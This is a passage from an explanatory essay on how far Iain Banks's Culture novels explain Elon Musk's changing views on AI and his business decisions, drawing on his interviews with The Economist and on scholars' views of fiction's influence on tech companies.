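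Musk's admiration for the novels has also outlasted a large change in his views on AI. He once feared that people would become an AI's pet Labradors at best, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of the Labradors in 2026, he answered that they are "pretty happy creatures". He had been praising Banks since at least 2018, so the books don't easily explain why he became more relaxed. He explained the change to The Economist by saying that he couldn't see any way to stop AI and had decided to look on the bright side, a decision the Culture novels may have made more comfortable.

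Musk's stated reasons for his biggest decisions have nothing to do with Banks. He says he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had a near-monopoly on AI at the time. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, he holds more than 80% of the voting shares in SpaceX and defends this control as a way to pursue a colony on Mars without pressure for short-term profits. The Culture, by contrast, has a rule that people who want power should get less of it. His proposal that rival companies test each other's models resembles the way Minds watch one another in *Excession*, but the precedent he mentioned was the Motion Picture Association, which rates films for American cinemas.

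In *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, The Economist finds it paradoxical that one of the world's most power-hungry tycoons is helping to build a technology that he says will leave him powerless. Someone who believed in the Culture might do that gladly, and so might someone who thought the technology was coming anyway and wanted to own some of it in the meantime. What Musk says is closer to the second view.

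Boucher and McAvan think fiction helps to inspire and justify what these companies do, but they don't claim that it determines it. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a book inspired a plan or made an existing plan sound better. A document written before the decision would help, such as a memo showing that an executive changed a design or delayed a product because of something in a novel. None of the statements here is of that kind. Meanwhile, companies whose leaders may never have read a Culture novel are building similar systems. Musk told the magazine that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was getting quite close to the best American one, and that China's AI companies would have a good chance of leading if they had a lot of computing power.
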